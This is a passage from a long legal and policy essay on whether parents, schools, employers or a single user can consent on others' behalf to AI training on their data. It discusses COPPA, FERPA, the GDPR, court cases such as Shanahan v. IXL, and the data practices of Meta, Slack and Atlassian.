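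*Children's Digital Privacy and the Case Against Parental Consent*, a *Texas Law Review* essay, traces the weakness of parental consent to COPPA's origins. In 1998 Congress worried mainly about strangers in chat rooms, a danger any parent could understand. Parents now have to judge what companies might later do with a child's data. Even a careful parent cannot foresee the harm, because it depends on what somebody later combines the data with.

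The essay also draws on the law of physical injury. Before a child goes on a commercial outing, the organiser may ask a parent to sign away the child's right to sue. Many courts refuse to enforce such waivers, even though a broken leg is much easier to imagine than a privacy harm. Courts are more willing to uphold waivers for schools and charities, partly to protect them from heavy costs. The essay argues that courts should treat online companies like the organiser of the outing, because they are also commercial. It recommends that legislators restrict what companies may do with children's data. Until they do, it recommends that courts strike down parental consent forms for children aged 13 to 17 and allow privacy lawsuits.

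The comparison supports a narrower conclusion. When a court throws out a mother's waiver for her son's riding lesson, it finds that she could not excuse the stable from paying if its carelessness hurt him, not that she had no right to let him ride. By the same reasoning, parents could agree to the training but could not give up the child's right to sue over a leak or misuse. Doe's challenge to the arbitration clause fits that reasoning better than her claim that the whole agreement is void.

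There is also a good argument for parental consent, which is that the choice would otherwise fall to the company, the government or the child, and none of them is clearly better placed to judge what suits a particular nine-year-old. Some families will welcome a speech tool that learns from their child's voice, and others will find it intrusive. A flat ban would overrule the first group. Asking parents also forces a company to state its purposes in writing, so regulators can hold it to them. The case against Amazon, for example, rested partly on what it had told parents.

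COPPA doesn't rely on consent alone, either. Its security rules and its limits on retention and excessive collection apply even if a parent would waive them. This is close to what the essay recommends, although none of those limits clearly stops a company from training its own models. The best improvement would be to ask parents about that training separately too, with no penalty for refusing. Parents would have one more request to deal with, but they could understand it without predicting every harm.

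### Finding out who is a child

A company cannot ask a child's parents unless it knows that she is a child. The Youth AI Privacy Act, a US Senate bill, would require AI companies to adopt special privacy rules and "safe design features" for young users. In August 2026, as the Senate Commerce Committee was preparing to consider the bill, Daly (2026) argued in *The Youth AI Privacy Act's Privacy Paradox*, written for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, that a law protecting only minors would lead companies to collect more data to find out who the minors are. Daly also objects that adults would have to prove their age and that some people might lose access to lawful speech.

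This objection is serious for a general chatbot but hardly matters for the bear app, which can treat every user as a child. It applies fully to what Doe wants, because to verify a parent's permission for every 16-year-old, OpenAI would need to identify the teenagers among its users and then check their parents' identities.

Companies can reduce the extra risk but not remove it. Under COPPA they must promptly delete a parent's ID and face photograph after matching them, and a service need not keep a visitor's exact age. The FTC also refused to let companies collect children's photographs to estimate their age without a parent's consent. But users have to trust that companies delete the ID and photograph. A simpler answer would be for companies to ask everyone before training on their conversations. They would still need to identify children in order to ask their parents, but anyone who declined,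 whatever their age, would have no reason to hand over an ID.

### Article 8 in Europe

Under Article 8 of the EU's GDPR, a child can by default consent to an online service's use of her data from age 16, but each country may set the age as low as 13. Below her country's age limit, someone with parental responsibility must consent or authorise the child's consent. A 14-year-old may therefore decide for herself in one country and need a parent's agreement in another.

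The GDPR requires companies to make "reasonable efforts" to verify a parent's agreement. It does not define the phrase, and it has no list of approved methods like the FTC's, but regulators expect more effort when the risk is higher. Article 8 covers services "offered directly to a child", which regulators interpret to include general services that a company can foresee many children using. Companies therefore find it harder in Europe than in the United States to avoid the rules by not knowing their users' ages. Faisal criticises Article 8 for treating toddlers and adolescents just below the age threshold alike. He proposes a common age threshold across the EU, stricter checks as the risk rises, and more say for children as they mature.

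Article 8 does not change national contract law, so a 15-year-old might validly consent to the use of her data in a country where she could not sign up for the service without a parent. Doe challenges the permission to use data by challenging the contract, and that argument would not transfer easily to the GDPR. Article 8 also applies only when a company relies on consent. The GDPR offers other grounds, including legitimate interests, under which a company weighs its own reasons for using the data against the rights of the people concerned. A company that could justify training that way would not have to ask a parent, although it would have to give particular weight to the data being a child's.

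## Can a school agree in the parents' place?

Much of the data companies hold about children comes through classrooms, where school districts often accept an app's terms before any parent hears of it. In the United States, COPPA limits what an online service may collect from a child under 13. A separate law governs what schools may do with their records on pupils of any age.

### Education records under FERPA

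The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), passed in 1974, applies to schools that receive certain federal education funds, as nearly all public schools do. By default, a school must get a parent's written consent before it releases a student's education records, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) and Its Exceptions* (2026). Education records are materials that relate directly to the student and that the school, or someone acting for it, maintains. An essay that a tutoring company stores for a school would probably count as an education record.

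These rights pass to the student when she turns 18 or enrols in college. From then on the school needs her consent instead of her parents'. It does not have to ask her about records it released earlier, so the transfer gives her less control than re-consent would.

Of FERPA's exceptions to the consent requirement, the one for school officials matters most for software. A school may treat an outside company as a school official if the company does work that school staff would otherwise do and the school keeps direct control over the company's use of the records. The company must also have a "legitimate educational interest", which the school defines in an annual notice to parents, and it may use the records only for the purpose for which it received them. The school does not have to ask parents about a particular company. The annual notice may be parents' only indication that companies can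 receive the records, and in 2025 the U.S. Department of Education said that many state and local agencies did not appear to be notifying families properly.

Another exception covers studies that an outside organisation carries out for a school to develop tests, administer student aid or improve teaching. According to the Congressional Research Service, the organisation must ensure that only its own representatives can identify the students, and it must destroy the identifying information once it no longer needs it.

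The exception for de-identified records is much broader. A school, or a company that received records from it, may release the records without consent once it reasonably concludes that nobody could identify the student, even by combining the records with other available information.

Parents cannot sue a school for breaking these rules. The Department of Education investigates complaints and can withhold federal money, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). A company that misuses a school's records can lose access to them for at least five years.

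### What a school can allow with a pupil's essay

Suppose a district hires a tutoring company to comment on essays by 14-year-olds, who are too old for COPPA to cover. The company first wants to use the essays to give feedback, later to improve its feedback tool, and finally to train a general language model that it will sell to businesses.

The school can agree to the feedback. A teacher would otherwise mark the essays herself, so the company is doing the school's work.

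The law is unclear when a company wants to use pupils' data to improve the tool. Say the software keeps marking correct sentences by bilingual pupils as mistakes, and the company wants to retrain it on teachers' corrections. Model contract terms that the Department of Education published in 2015 allow a provider to use data for "improving services under this Agreement", so the department evidently saw some improvement as part of the service. But those terms are only guidance, and they predate today's language models. The school official exception depends on the school's direct control of the records, and a district has little control over how an essay affects a trained model. The company could answer that a model's parameters are not an education record. FERPA's regulations do not mention training, so they do not settle the question.

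The school's authority does not cover training the company's general model. Building a product for law firms is not work a teacher would otherwise have done, and the school did not share the essays for that purpose. The studies exception does not apply either, because the company would be working for itself. The company would need written consent from each parent, or from any student who had turned 18.

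Unless its contract forbids this, however, the company could remove identifying details from the essays and then train any model it liked on them. Hospitals can release scans in a similar way, but essays are harder to anonymise. A girl in a small town who writes about her father's arrest has identified herself without naming anyone, and software that only deletes names would leave the arrest in. The company that wants the essays may also decide whether they are anonymous enough.

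### School consent under COPPA

If the pupils were nine, COPPA would also require the company to get verifiable parental consent, and the statute does not mention schools. When the FTC wrote the original rule in 1999, commenters worried that one or two missing forms could stop a whole class from using the internet. The FTC replied that schools could act as go-betweens or as the parents' agent. A company that had told a school about its practices could presume that the school had based its approval on consent already obtained from parents. Many schools did collect consent forms at the start of the year, so on this account the school was mostly passing on the parents' decision.

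Later guidance gave schools a larger role. The FTC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission* (2024) quotes a 2020 FTC staff post, under which schools "can consent on behalf of parents" if the company uses the information for an educational purpose that the school has authorised and "for no other commercial purpose". A school acting on that guidance is a true proxy, because its consent does not depend on any parent's agreement.

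In 2024 the FTC proposed writing this into the COPPA rule. It argued that schools often stand in for parents when they choose how to teach, and that chasing every family would raise costs and might drive some companies out of the market. If a few parents refused, a school would have to give up the software for the whole class or run a second system for those children. A simple calculation shows how often that might happen. If each family in a class of 25 is 95% likely to agree, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is

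0.95²⁵ ≈ 0.28

so about seven classes in ten would have at least one child without permission. The researchers behind the Washington preschool study said they would have left out any such class. A school could also give one or two children a paper exercise, so the calculation is a better argument for planning an alternative than for not asking.

The FTC's other, stronger argument was that a parent can consent to almost anything, including advertising, whereas a school could have agreed only to educational uses. The proposed definition of those uses would have included improving the service the school chose, which might have settled part of the essay case for younger pupils.

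The FTC left all of this out of the final rule in 2025. The Department of Education was planning to change FERPA's rules on disclosing records to third parties, and the FTC did not want to adopt provisions that might conflict with those changes. It said it would keep enforcing COPPA in schools under its existing guidance.

The US Department of Education aimed to propose changes to FERPA in January 2026, according to EDUCAUSE Review's *Spring 2025 Regulatory Agenda Highlights* (2025). By July, the law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) was telling clients to expect the proposal in September, with revisions covering the definition of education records, disclosures to vendors, and enforcement. The department does not appear to have published a proposal as of early December 2026.

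The guidance may not be secure. Ferguson (2024), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, expressed "substantial reservations" about whether schools can consent for parents, because he saw nothing in COPPA that limits parents' rights while their children are at school. Since COPPA overrides inconsistent state laws, he thought companies might have to ask parents even where a state lets schools decide. He left the question open, and he became the FTC's chair in January 2025.

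### Edmodo and the limits of a school's approval

Edmodo ran an online platform where teachers set work and messaged their classes. Its free version carried advertising. In May 2023 the Justice Department sued the company on the FTC's behalf, alleging that it had used children's personal information to target advertisements without their parents' consent. Edmodo's terms made schools and teachers "solely" responsible for complying with COPPA, but the company had not told them enough about its data collection for them to tell parents about it or make an informed decision themselves.

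Edmodo settled. The FTC set a $6 million penalty but suspended it because the company, which had already closed its US service, could not pay. The order barred Edmodo from using data collected on a school's authority for anything other than education. It also required the company to delete models and algorithms built with children's data collected without parental consent or school authorisation. The terms the FTC announced in the Alexa case later that month did not include this deletion requirement.

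The case settled, so no court ruled on how far a school's authority extends. Training a general language model, like advertising, has little to do with a child's lessons, so the FTC would probably treat it as a separate commercial purpose. The company would then need the parents' consent.

Edmodo's free version also shows why a school may be a poor judge of whether to consent for its pupils. The school got a useful product at no charge in exchange for its pupils' data. A district that accepts a discount in return for training rights has a conflict of interest that should disqualify it from acting as a proxy.

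### *Shanahan v. IXL Learning*

Three Kansas mothers sued IXL Learning in 2024. Their children's schools used its software as part of the curriculum, and the mothers alleged that it had collected and sold their children's data without consent. IXL asked the court to send the dispute to private arbitration. The mothers had never signed anything with IXL, but their school districts had accepted terms that included an arbitration clause. IXL argued that the districts had accepted the terms as the parents' agents, so the parents were bound by them too.

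Judge Rita Lin rejected that argument in 2024, and IXL appealed. The FTC's *Brief for Amicus Curiae Federal Trade Commission in Support of Appellees* (2025) supported the mothers, arguing that COPPA makes no one an agent, and that even if it did, a school could speak for parents only on notice and consent to data collection. On that narrower power, the FTC said only that the COPPA rule "does not preclude" schools from acting for parents, which is weaker than its staff's 2020 statement that they can.

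In *Shanahan v. IXL Learning, Inc* (13 April 2026), the Ninth Circuit upheld Lin's finding that the schools were not the parents' agents. IXL had relied on a sentence in its terms in which schools promised that they had authority to consent for parents. Under California law, a supposed agent's claims alone cannot prove that it is an agent. The promise also covered only the collection of data from children under 13, so it gave the schools no power to give up a family's right to go to court.

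The judges reversed Lin on a different point. In California, a person who voluntarily accepts the benefits of a transaction, knowing the facts, also accepts its obligations. The mothers knew about IXL's terms when they sued, and their complaint suggested that their children were still using the software. Lin had found no proof that this use was voluntary, because Kansas requires children to attend school. The Ninth Circuit held that the mothers had to prove that their acceptance was *not* voluntary. It compared them to drivers, who must by law buy insurance but are still bound by the policy. It added that Kansas law does not require children to use IXL. Lin must now examine what each mother knew and when, and whether her child's continued use was voluntary.

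The decision is not binding precedent, and neither court has decided whether IXL misused any data or whether the districts could consent to its collection. The reversal could still mean, oddly, that a parent who reads the terms and leaves her child in the class is more likely to be bound by them than one who never hears of them.

The comparison with car insurance is also weak. A driver can compare policies and choose an insurer, but these mothers chose neither the software nor its terms. The Department of Education takes pressure on pupils more seriously when it comes to surveys. Federal law requires parental consent before pupils take certain surveys that reveal sensitive information about them or their families. *Mental health screenings, surveys require parental consent, Education Department says* (Modan, 2026) reports that the department now automatically treats such surveys as "required"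 because pupils may feel influenced to fill them out. A pupil whose teacher tells her to log in to IXL surely feels at least as much influence.

### State laws and England's copyright rule

States can be stricter than the federal government, and many are trying. In 2026, 31 states introduced 134 bills on AI in education, according to the New Mexico Legislature. The older student privacy laws that already apply to training differ most on product improvement, which FERPA leaves unclear.

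California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act of 2014 bars educational companies from selling pupils' information or using it for targeted advertising. They may use it to maintain and improve their own service, and may use de-identified information to improve educational products. The tutoring company could therefore retrain its feedback tool in California, but a general model for businesses is hard to describe as an educational product. New York's rules forbid companies to use identifiable student data for commercial purposes, including "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". Read literally, that could stop the company from retraining the feedback tool even to correct its mistakes with bilingual pupils.

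New Mexico is writing its rules after a dispute over Amira, a reading test that listens to children read aloud and catches their errors. The state adopted Amira after its maker bought the company that supplied the earlier test, and has required it from kindergarten to second grade since the 2025-26 school year. *School Districts Push Back Against State-Required AI Reading Assessments* (Robbins, 2026) reports that parents in Santa Fe feared the company was using children's voices to train commercial products. Sally DeRadke, the mother of a second grader in Albuquerque, said the software had collected her child's data for a year "without my knowledge or consent".

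The superintendent in Los Alamos could not tell families where the recordings were or who had access to them, so her district switched to a test that teachers give in person. By 1 September, 18 of the state's 189 districts and charter schools had chosen an alternative, according to *Lawmakers voice concerns over use of Amira AI in public schools* (Romero, 2026). In November the state proposed a student privacy rule that would allow some AI training and exempt existing contracts, according to *New Mexico student privacy proposal would allow some AI training* (Willis, 2026). Parents had been complaining about those existing contracts. The education department says that Amira's recordings are not voiceprints, but COPPA covers them either way.

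In England, the answer depends partly on copyright. Pupils generally own the copyright in their original work, including homework. The Department for Education therefore tells schools that they must not let anyone train a generative model on that work without permission, unless a copyright exception applies. If the pupil is under 18, the permission must come from a parent or guardian, and a head teacher cannot give it instead. Schools can still adopt AI tools without asking every family, since data protection law does not usually require consent for a school's ordinary work.

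The English rule is clearer than FERPA, and it still applies after a pupil's name is removed because she still owns the copyright. But it protects authorship better than privacy. If a company wanted a recording of a five-year-old reading a published story aloud, the rule might give her little protection because she did not write the story.

American pupils own the copyright in their essays too, but that has not always let them control how the essays are used. In *A.V. v. iParadigms* (2009), four high school students sued the company behind the plagiarism checker Turnitin for keeping their essays in its database. A federal appeals court held that this was fair use, partly because the company used the essays to detect copying rather than for what they expressed. A company that trained a model to write essays would find that argument harder to make.

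### What a large buyer can negotiate

The best argument for letting schools decide is that a district can get terms that no parent could. A parent who dislikes a clause in an app's terms can only accept it or refuse the app, but a district with 50,000 pupils can ask the company to delete the clause. A district can also employ lawyers and security staff to read the contract, though the smallest districts may have neither.

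Teachers' unions have recently shown what terms a large buyer can get. In September 2026 Microsoft signed the National Academy for AI Instruction's *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), a contract drawn up by a training body that the unions run with AI companies. It forbids a company to train or improve AI models on data from pupils or teachers, even after de-identification, and it applies to data the company already holds. A narrow exception allows safety work, such as improving a filter that detects threats of self-harm. Under these terms, the tutoring company could not use the essays to train either the feedback tool or the general model. Anthropic signed a similar agreement on 10 November, which applies to its existing contracts with districts (Modan, 2026, *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions*).

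Fortune (2026) reports that districts can copy the terms into their own contracts, and can cancel a contract and seek damages if a company breaks the terms. FERPA gives parents nothing comparable. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) says schools in New York City and Los Angeles have adopted similar frameworks.

The standard has gaps. It protects a district only if the district asks for protection, and each company's commitment lasts two years unless both sides renew it, although the ban on training survives indefinitely. It covers products designed mainly for education, so a school that uses a general office assistant may get none of these protections. When a company only processes data on a school's behalf, the standard makes the school responsible for obtaining any parental consent the law requires for pupils under 13. But the FTC said in 2022 that "responsibility for COPPA compliance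 is on businesses, not schools or parents", and Edmodo got into trouble partly for passing that responsibility on to teachers. The standard does at least require companies to explain what they collect and provide a way to record who has consented.

Parents did not negotiate the standard either. Unions represent teachers, whose own data the standard protects and whose interests will not always match a child's. But teachers and children both have good reasons to refuse AI training on their data.

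### When attendance is compulsory

The main objection is that families cannot easily leave, and bargaining power does not change that. A parent who dislikes a speech app can delete it, but one who dislikes her child's reading test may have to change schools, teach the child at home or argue with the teacher. Refusing the test can also harm the child. Amira is Albuquerque's required screening test for dyslexia, so a child who just skips it might miss a diagnosis. DeRadke wanted the school to assess her child by another method instead, and Los Alamos showed that one existed.

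Schools can legitimately make some decisions for children who are required to attend. They choose textbooks and exams, and few parents expect a veto, because those choices are part of teaching. The same reason supports letting a school choose a feedback tool, provided that it checks the company's security and offers an alternative to families with a serious objection. If state law allows it, a school could also reasonably let the company use pupils' essays to fix the tool's errors for the pupils who use it, because this is close enough to teaching. The school should tell parents and require the company to delete the essays afterwards.

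Training a general model is not part of teaching, so compulsory attendance is a reason against letting the school consent. The state requires children to come to school so that they can learn. If a district uses that requirement to supply a company with their essays, it is also forcing them to contribute data. If the district thinks the company's payment would help the same pupils, for example by buying books, it could make that case to parents and let them choose.

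A district can still use its bargaining power to refuse training on any student's work. A family that wants to contribute essays loses very little, because it can give them to a developer directly. If a company still wants essays from other families, the district could let it write to parents through the school, with a form separate from the one for the tutoring. No reply would mean no, teachers would not collect the forms, and a child whose parents refused would keep the same tutor.

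## Can an employer agree for its workers and customers?

Parents and schools agree on behalf of children partly because children cannot weigh the decision themselves. Most workers can, so a company that wants to train a model on its employees' messages could ask them. If it agrees in their place, it needs a different justification, usually that it owns the work or runs the computers.

### What a company owns and what it only controls

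In one morning, an insurance claims handler might write a report on a flooded kitchen, phone the policyholder, and tell a colleague about her own divorce on the company's chat system. All of this ends up on the company's servers, but the company has a different claim to each part.

The report belongs to the company. Under US and English copyright law, an employer normally owns what its employees write as part of their jobs, so the insurer could license thousands of such reports to an AI developer without infringing copyright. It would still have to protect the policyholders' personal details.

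The company has authority over its chat system, though it does not own the friendships between the people who use it. It can decide who has an account, how long to keep messages and when to search them for leaked secrets. It has that authority in order to run the business safely, and being allowed to open a message to investigate a leak does not give it the right to sell that message.

The insurer has an even weaker claim to the worker's voice. It may have good reasons to record her calls, such as settling a later dispute. But if it trained a speech model on a year of those calls, it could keep using her voice to answer the phone after she resigned, which she did not agree to by taking the job.

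The insurer's signature therefore adds least where she has the most at stake, because the insurer can waive its own objections, such as those based on copyright or trade secrets, but not hers.

Workers can overstep in the same way. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that OpenAI was reportedly asking contractors to upload real presentations and spreadsheets from previous jobs, after removing confidential material. A contractor may sell her own labour, but those files probably belonged to her former employers, and some may have described their clients.

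### Why regulators doubt a worker's consent

European regulators doubt that the claims handler could answer freely if she were asked directly. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) explain that employees depend on their employer and are unlikely to be able to refuse without fearing the consequences, so consent "cannot and should not" be the legal basis for most data processing at work. WP29, the Board's predecessor, had already concluded that employees are "seldom" able to give, refuse or revoke consent freely.

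The Board allows an exception when refusing has no adverse consequences at all. In its example, a film crew wants to film in part of an office, and the employer asks the people who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until filming ends. An insurer might meet that standard by inviting staff to volunteer their calls, if their managers never learned who had declined.

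Illinois's biometric privacy law requires companies to get a written release before collecting a person's voiceprint or face scan, but it lets employers make signing a condition of employment. The claims handler would learn what the company planned to collect, but she could refuse only by giving up the job.

The regulators accept that workers understand the question, but they doubt that an employer can tell whether a worker agreed willingly or out of fear. Disregarding workers' consent can seem condescending, since adults make harder decisions than this under financial pressure, but the regulators' exception still lets willing workers volunteer.

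European employers usually rely on legal grounds other than consent. They need an employee's bank details to pay her under the contract, and they must keep some records for the tax authorities. Neither ground fits AI training well, since the insurer can employ the claims handler without building a speech model. That leaves legitimate interests, which requires weighing the company's interests against the worker's. The claims handler can object, and the company needs a further justification for using sensitive information, such as a message about her health.

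Awkwardly, the rules that protect workers from being pressured into consenting can also let an employer use their data without asking them. The balancing test then has to provide most of the protection that consent would have given.

### What works councils and unions can agree to

Collective bargaining reduces the pressure on workers to agree, because no single worker has to refuse alone. In Germany, staff can elect a works council to represent them, and an employer generally needs its agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees.

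*MK v K GmbH* (2024), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, showed the limits of such agreements. A German company wanted to test Workday, a personnel management system, on a server belonging to its parent company in the United States. The works council agreed that the company could transfer a short list of details, including names, start dates and work phone numbers. The council's chairman then sued, alleging that the company had also sent his pay details, tax number, nationality and marital status.

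Germany's Federal Labour Court asked whether judges should defer to such agreements. According to LexBlog, the Court of Justice held that works agreements must meet the GDPR's general requirements and that courts may review them in full. It disagreed with one argument for deference, that the two sides know the company's daily business and have usually struck a fair balance. Bird & Bird's *Germany* reports that in May 2025 the German court awarded the chairman €200 for losing control of his data.

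The case concerned a software test, but the reasoning applies equally to training. A works council could not make it lawful to train on every employee's messages if the training was unnecessary. That limit matters most to workers in the minority, such as a claims handler who strongly objects to having calls recorded when the council accepts it in return for higher pay. Such an agreement works better as an extra requirement for the employer than as a replacement for each worker's rights.

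Unions can bargain for a ban, as American teachers' unions have done with classroom software, but they don't always get one. In its 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, the Writers Guild of America won limits on the use of AI in screenwriting, but it only reserved the right to argue that training AI on writers' scripts was prohibited. Most American office workers have no union to make that argument for them.

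### India's exception for employment

India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 avoids the problem of pressured consent by not requiring consent for employment purposes. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, discuss the act's consent rules (Section 6) separately from its "legitimate uses" (Section 7). One of these uses is processing "for the purposes of employment" or to protect the employer from loss or liability. The act's examples include preventing corporate espionage, protecting trade secrets and providing a benefit that an employee has requested. This part of the act takes effect in May 2027, under the timetable the government published in November 2025.

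Payroll is obviously an employment purpose, but the act does not specify whether training a model is. Training a model to check the company's own expense claims for fraud might qualify, because it protects the employer from loss. Training an AI agent on how employees do their work, then selling it to other firms, is much harder to classify as an employment purpose, because it serves a separate business and resembles none of the act's examples.

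If "the purposes of employment" covered everything staff do in paid time, there would have been little point in adding espionage and employee benefits. An employer could still argue for that broad reading, and the drafting history gives it some support. A 2019 draft listed specific tasks, such as recruitment and checking attendance, and applied only when consent was inappropriate or would take disproportionate effort, but Parliament dropped those limits.

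India's data protection act gives people the right to see and erase their data mainly when they consented to its use. A worker whose employer relied on the act's employment exception would therefore lose those rights as well as the choice to consent. The exception also does not address a policyholder recorded on the same call.

### Workplace software that only the account owner controls

Often the employer's agreement is just a setting in software it has bought. In May 2024 users of Slack, a workplace messaging service, objected to the company training models on their employers' data. Slack explained in its *Privacy Principles* that it analysed messages and files to develop models for features such as emoji suggestions. It did not train generative models on them, and it promised that models shared between customers could not reproduce their data. An organisation could opt out only if a workspace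 owner contacted Slack.

Employers had agreed, most of them probably by leaving the default setting unchanged. Everyone who had written a message was affected, and could refuse only by persuading the workspace owner to opt out or by writing less. The Freedom of the Press Foundation noted that Slack responded to the criticism by clarifying that it did not build generative models with the data. Slack now says that it does not use customers' messages or files to train generative models or the predictive models it shares between customers.

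Atlassian makes Jira, which teams use to track tasks, and Confluence, where they write shared documents. Since 17 August 2026, it has used customers' data to improve its products for everyone, after removing names and email addresses and combining it with other data. Atlassian's *Data practices built for responsible AI* describes two kinds of data. "In-app data" is what people write, such as page content and comments. "Metadata" includes measurements, such as how complex a page is, and phrases many customers use when they talk to Atlassian's AI assistant.

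How much data an organisation can refuse to share with Atlassian depends on which plan it pays for. The Free and Standard plans share both in-app data and metadata by default, while Premium and Enterprise share only metadata. Any organisation's administrator can switch off in-app data, but only Enterprise customers can refuse to share metadata. Suppose a charity with five staff uses the Free plan and a bank uses Enterprise. If neither administrator opens the settings, Atlassian will use the charity's comments about its clients to improve its products, but not the bank's. Nobody at the charity has agreed to this in the ordinary sense, because Atlassian treats the administrator's inaction as consent for everyone.

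Atlassian offers more after a refusal than many companies do. According to its *Understand data contribution*, Atlassian removes in-app data from its datasets within 30 days and retrains models that learned from it, but may keep data for up to seven years if it can no longer link the data to a customer. However, an employee cannot start this process, and a former employee cannot see the setting.

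### Recording staff at Meta

Meta did not ask its staff. In April 2026 it told US employees that it would install software on their work computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and occasional screenshots. The recordings were meant to teach AI agents how people use computers, including how they choose from dropdown menus. When an employee asked how to opt out, the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, replied, "No there is no opt out on your work provided laptop", according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Bosworth also expected agents to "primarily do the work" eventually. That same week, Meta confirmed that it would lay off about 8,000 people, a tenth of its workforce.

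Meta said it would not use the recordings in performance reviews and had safeguards for sensitive content. But the tool covered more than 200 apps and websites, as Paul and Sterling reported for Reuters in May, and one of them was Gmail. Bosworth advised worried staff not to check personal email at work. That is reasonable advice for a company laptop, but it does nothing to protect the person who sent the email.

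Meta exempted staff in Europe from the tool because EU privacy law does not permit this kind of surveillance, according to *Meta’s Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* (Carolan, 2026). But if a colleague in Dublin wrote to someone in California who had the tool, it would still capture the exchange. Meta told staff that it separated the data from identifying details and therefore could not find or delete one person's records. Kleanthi Sardeli of the privacy group NOYB told Reuters that feeding an employee's chat into an AI model was "incompatible" with the reason for collecting it, which was to let people do their jobs. Meta told its Irish regulator that EU employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". That may be true, but the tool would still collect some of their data.

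The staff's objections had some effect. More than 1,800 people signed a petition against the programme. In June, Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026) reported that Meta would let some employees request exemptions and allow all employees to pause the recording for 30 minutes. Later that month, Meta suspended the programme because an internal security failure had exposed the data to other employees. According to *Meta Pauses Employee-Tracking Program Following Internal Data Leak*, a spokesperson said there was no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly.

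The programme was still suspended in September, when Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported that taking part would be optional if it resumed. Meta has not disclosed whether it trained any models on the recordings. Staff won the right to refuse only after the company had collected weeks of data, and the leak, rather than the petition, probably stopped the collection.

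### Selling a closed company's messages

A company that closes may still be able to sell its messages. In 2026 SimpleClosure, which helps startups shut down, launched Asset Hub, a service that lets them license their source code, documents, emails and Slack messages, according to Gizmodo. AI developers use such records to build simulated offices where agents practise tasks. SimpleClosure's chief executive, Dori Yona, described "a feeling of a gold rush" in a Forbes report excerpted in beSpacific's *AI's New Training Data*.

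Yona said the company had processed nearly 100 deals in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders, according to Futurism's *Whale Fall*. That is a little over $10,000 a deal. If a typical startup left behind 200,000 messages (a purely illustrative figure) and sold nothing else, each message would have brought in about five cents.

The founders decide whether to sell, but the sale also affects their former employees and the customers, job applicants and relatives who wrote to them. A current employee can at least complain to a manager, but a former one has lost her account and may never learn of the sale. SimpleClosure says it removes all personal identifiers first, but chat messages, like pupils' essays, can identify people without naming them.

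Founders who are closing a company also have a conflict of interest, because they may owe money and will no longer have to work with the staff. They have a strong case for selling the code, which the company owned and somebody may find useful, but owning the server is a much weaker reason to sell the years of conversation stored on it.

### Patients, callers and clients

The claims handler has at least signed a contract with the insurer, and she can resign. The policyholder on the call has no say in that contract, and probably heard a recorded message that the company might use the call for "training", which most people would take to mean training staff.

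Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025), in *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, study people who influence AI systems without a direct contract with them. They argue that such people need to be informed, then to consent, and then to have some power over the outcome, and that each requirement depends on the one before. The policyholder doesn't meet the first requirement, because she doesn't know which software the insurer uses. Even the 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers interviewed for the study were frustrated, though they know far more about AI than most callers do.

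Employers hold outsiders' data in less obvious places too. Meta's staff asked how the recording tool would avoid capturing users' personal information shown on employees' screens. Atlassian's new settings cover a help-desk product whose tickets can contain customers' complaints. If an administrator leaves the setting on, a complaint may become training data even if the customer has never heard of Atlassian.

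Some professions already treat this decision as the client's. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to get a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a generative AI tool that learns from what people type, and said a general clause in the lawyer's standard contract is not enough. The same approach would suit a therapist's notes or a patient's calls to a clinic. It suits a delivery company less well, because asking every caller to approve the use of a question about a lost parcel would take longer than answering it. For such calls, removing the caller's voice and address and giving her an easy way to refuse would probably be enough.

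### Where the employer's authority stops

There is a serious case for letting employers decide. Thousands of people contribute to an insurer's records, and the company could not function if each of them could veto every new use. The company is also legally responsible for those records. A large employer, like a large school district, has bargaining power with software suppliers. Companies have also always learned from their staff. A manager can watch the best claims handler at work and write a manual based on her methods without needing her permission.

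The comparison with a manual is persuasive when the model learns only the method. If the insurer trained a tool to fill in its claims forms, using past forms without the policyholders' details, it would be doing roughly what the manager did, and telling the staff beforehand would be enough. But a recording of everything on the claims handler's screen might include her passwords or her messages about her divorce, which a manual doesn't contain.

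The manual also stays in the company. If the insurer sold the tool to its competitors, the claims handler would be helping to make a product that she was not hired to make and that might replace her. Employers have not generally needed workers' consent to introduce machines, so the threat to her job does not give her a veto, but it is a good reason to ask for payment, preferably through a union or works council, before her skills are in the model and she loses bargaining power.

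An employer's argument that it needs everyone's data can be weak, as Meta's case shows. A company with tens of thousands of employees could surely find enough volunteers to show a model how dropdown menus work, especially if it paid them, as other companies already pay people to film their housework. Meta's statement that any future programme would be optional suggests that recording everyone was never necessary.

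## Can one person's post or click cover everyone in the data?

A woman photographs her son's sixth birthday party and posts the picture publicly on a social network. It shows her son, his grandmother and four of his friends. The network's terms, which she accepted years ago, allow the company to train AI models on public posts. She can agree for herself and, as his mother, for her son. But nobody asked the other five people in the picture, who are bystanders. The grandmother could have answered for herself, and the friends' parents could have answered for their children.

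Conversations raise the same problem. A phone call contains two people's words, and a family group chat may contain ten people's. When a teenager pastes a friend's message into a chatbot and asks how to reply, the company receives the friend's words along with hers. If the teenager has switched off training in her settings, she protects her friend too, but only by luck, since the friend has no setting to change.

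### What accepting the terms can cover

A contract binds the people who make it. Photographers usually own the copyright in their pictures, so the woman can license her pictures to the network, and most networks' terms include such a licence. But owning the copyright gives her no authority over the grandmother's privacy. Commercial photographers ask the people they photograph to sign a release for this reason.

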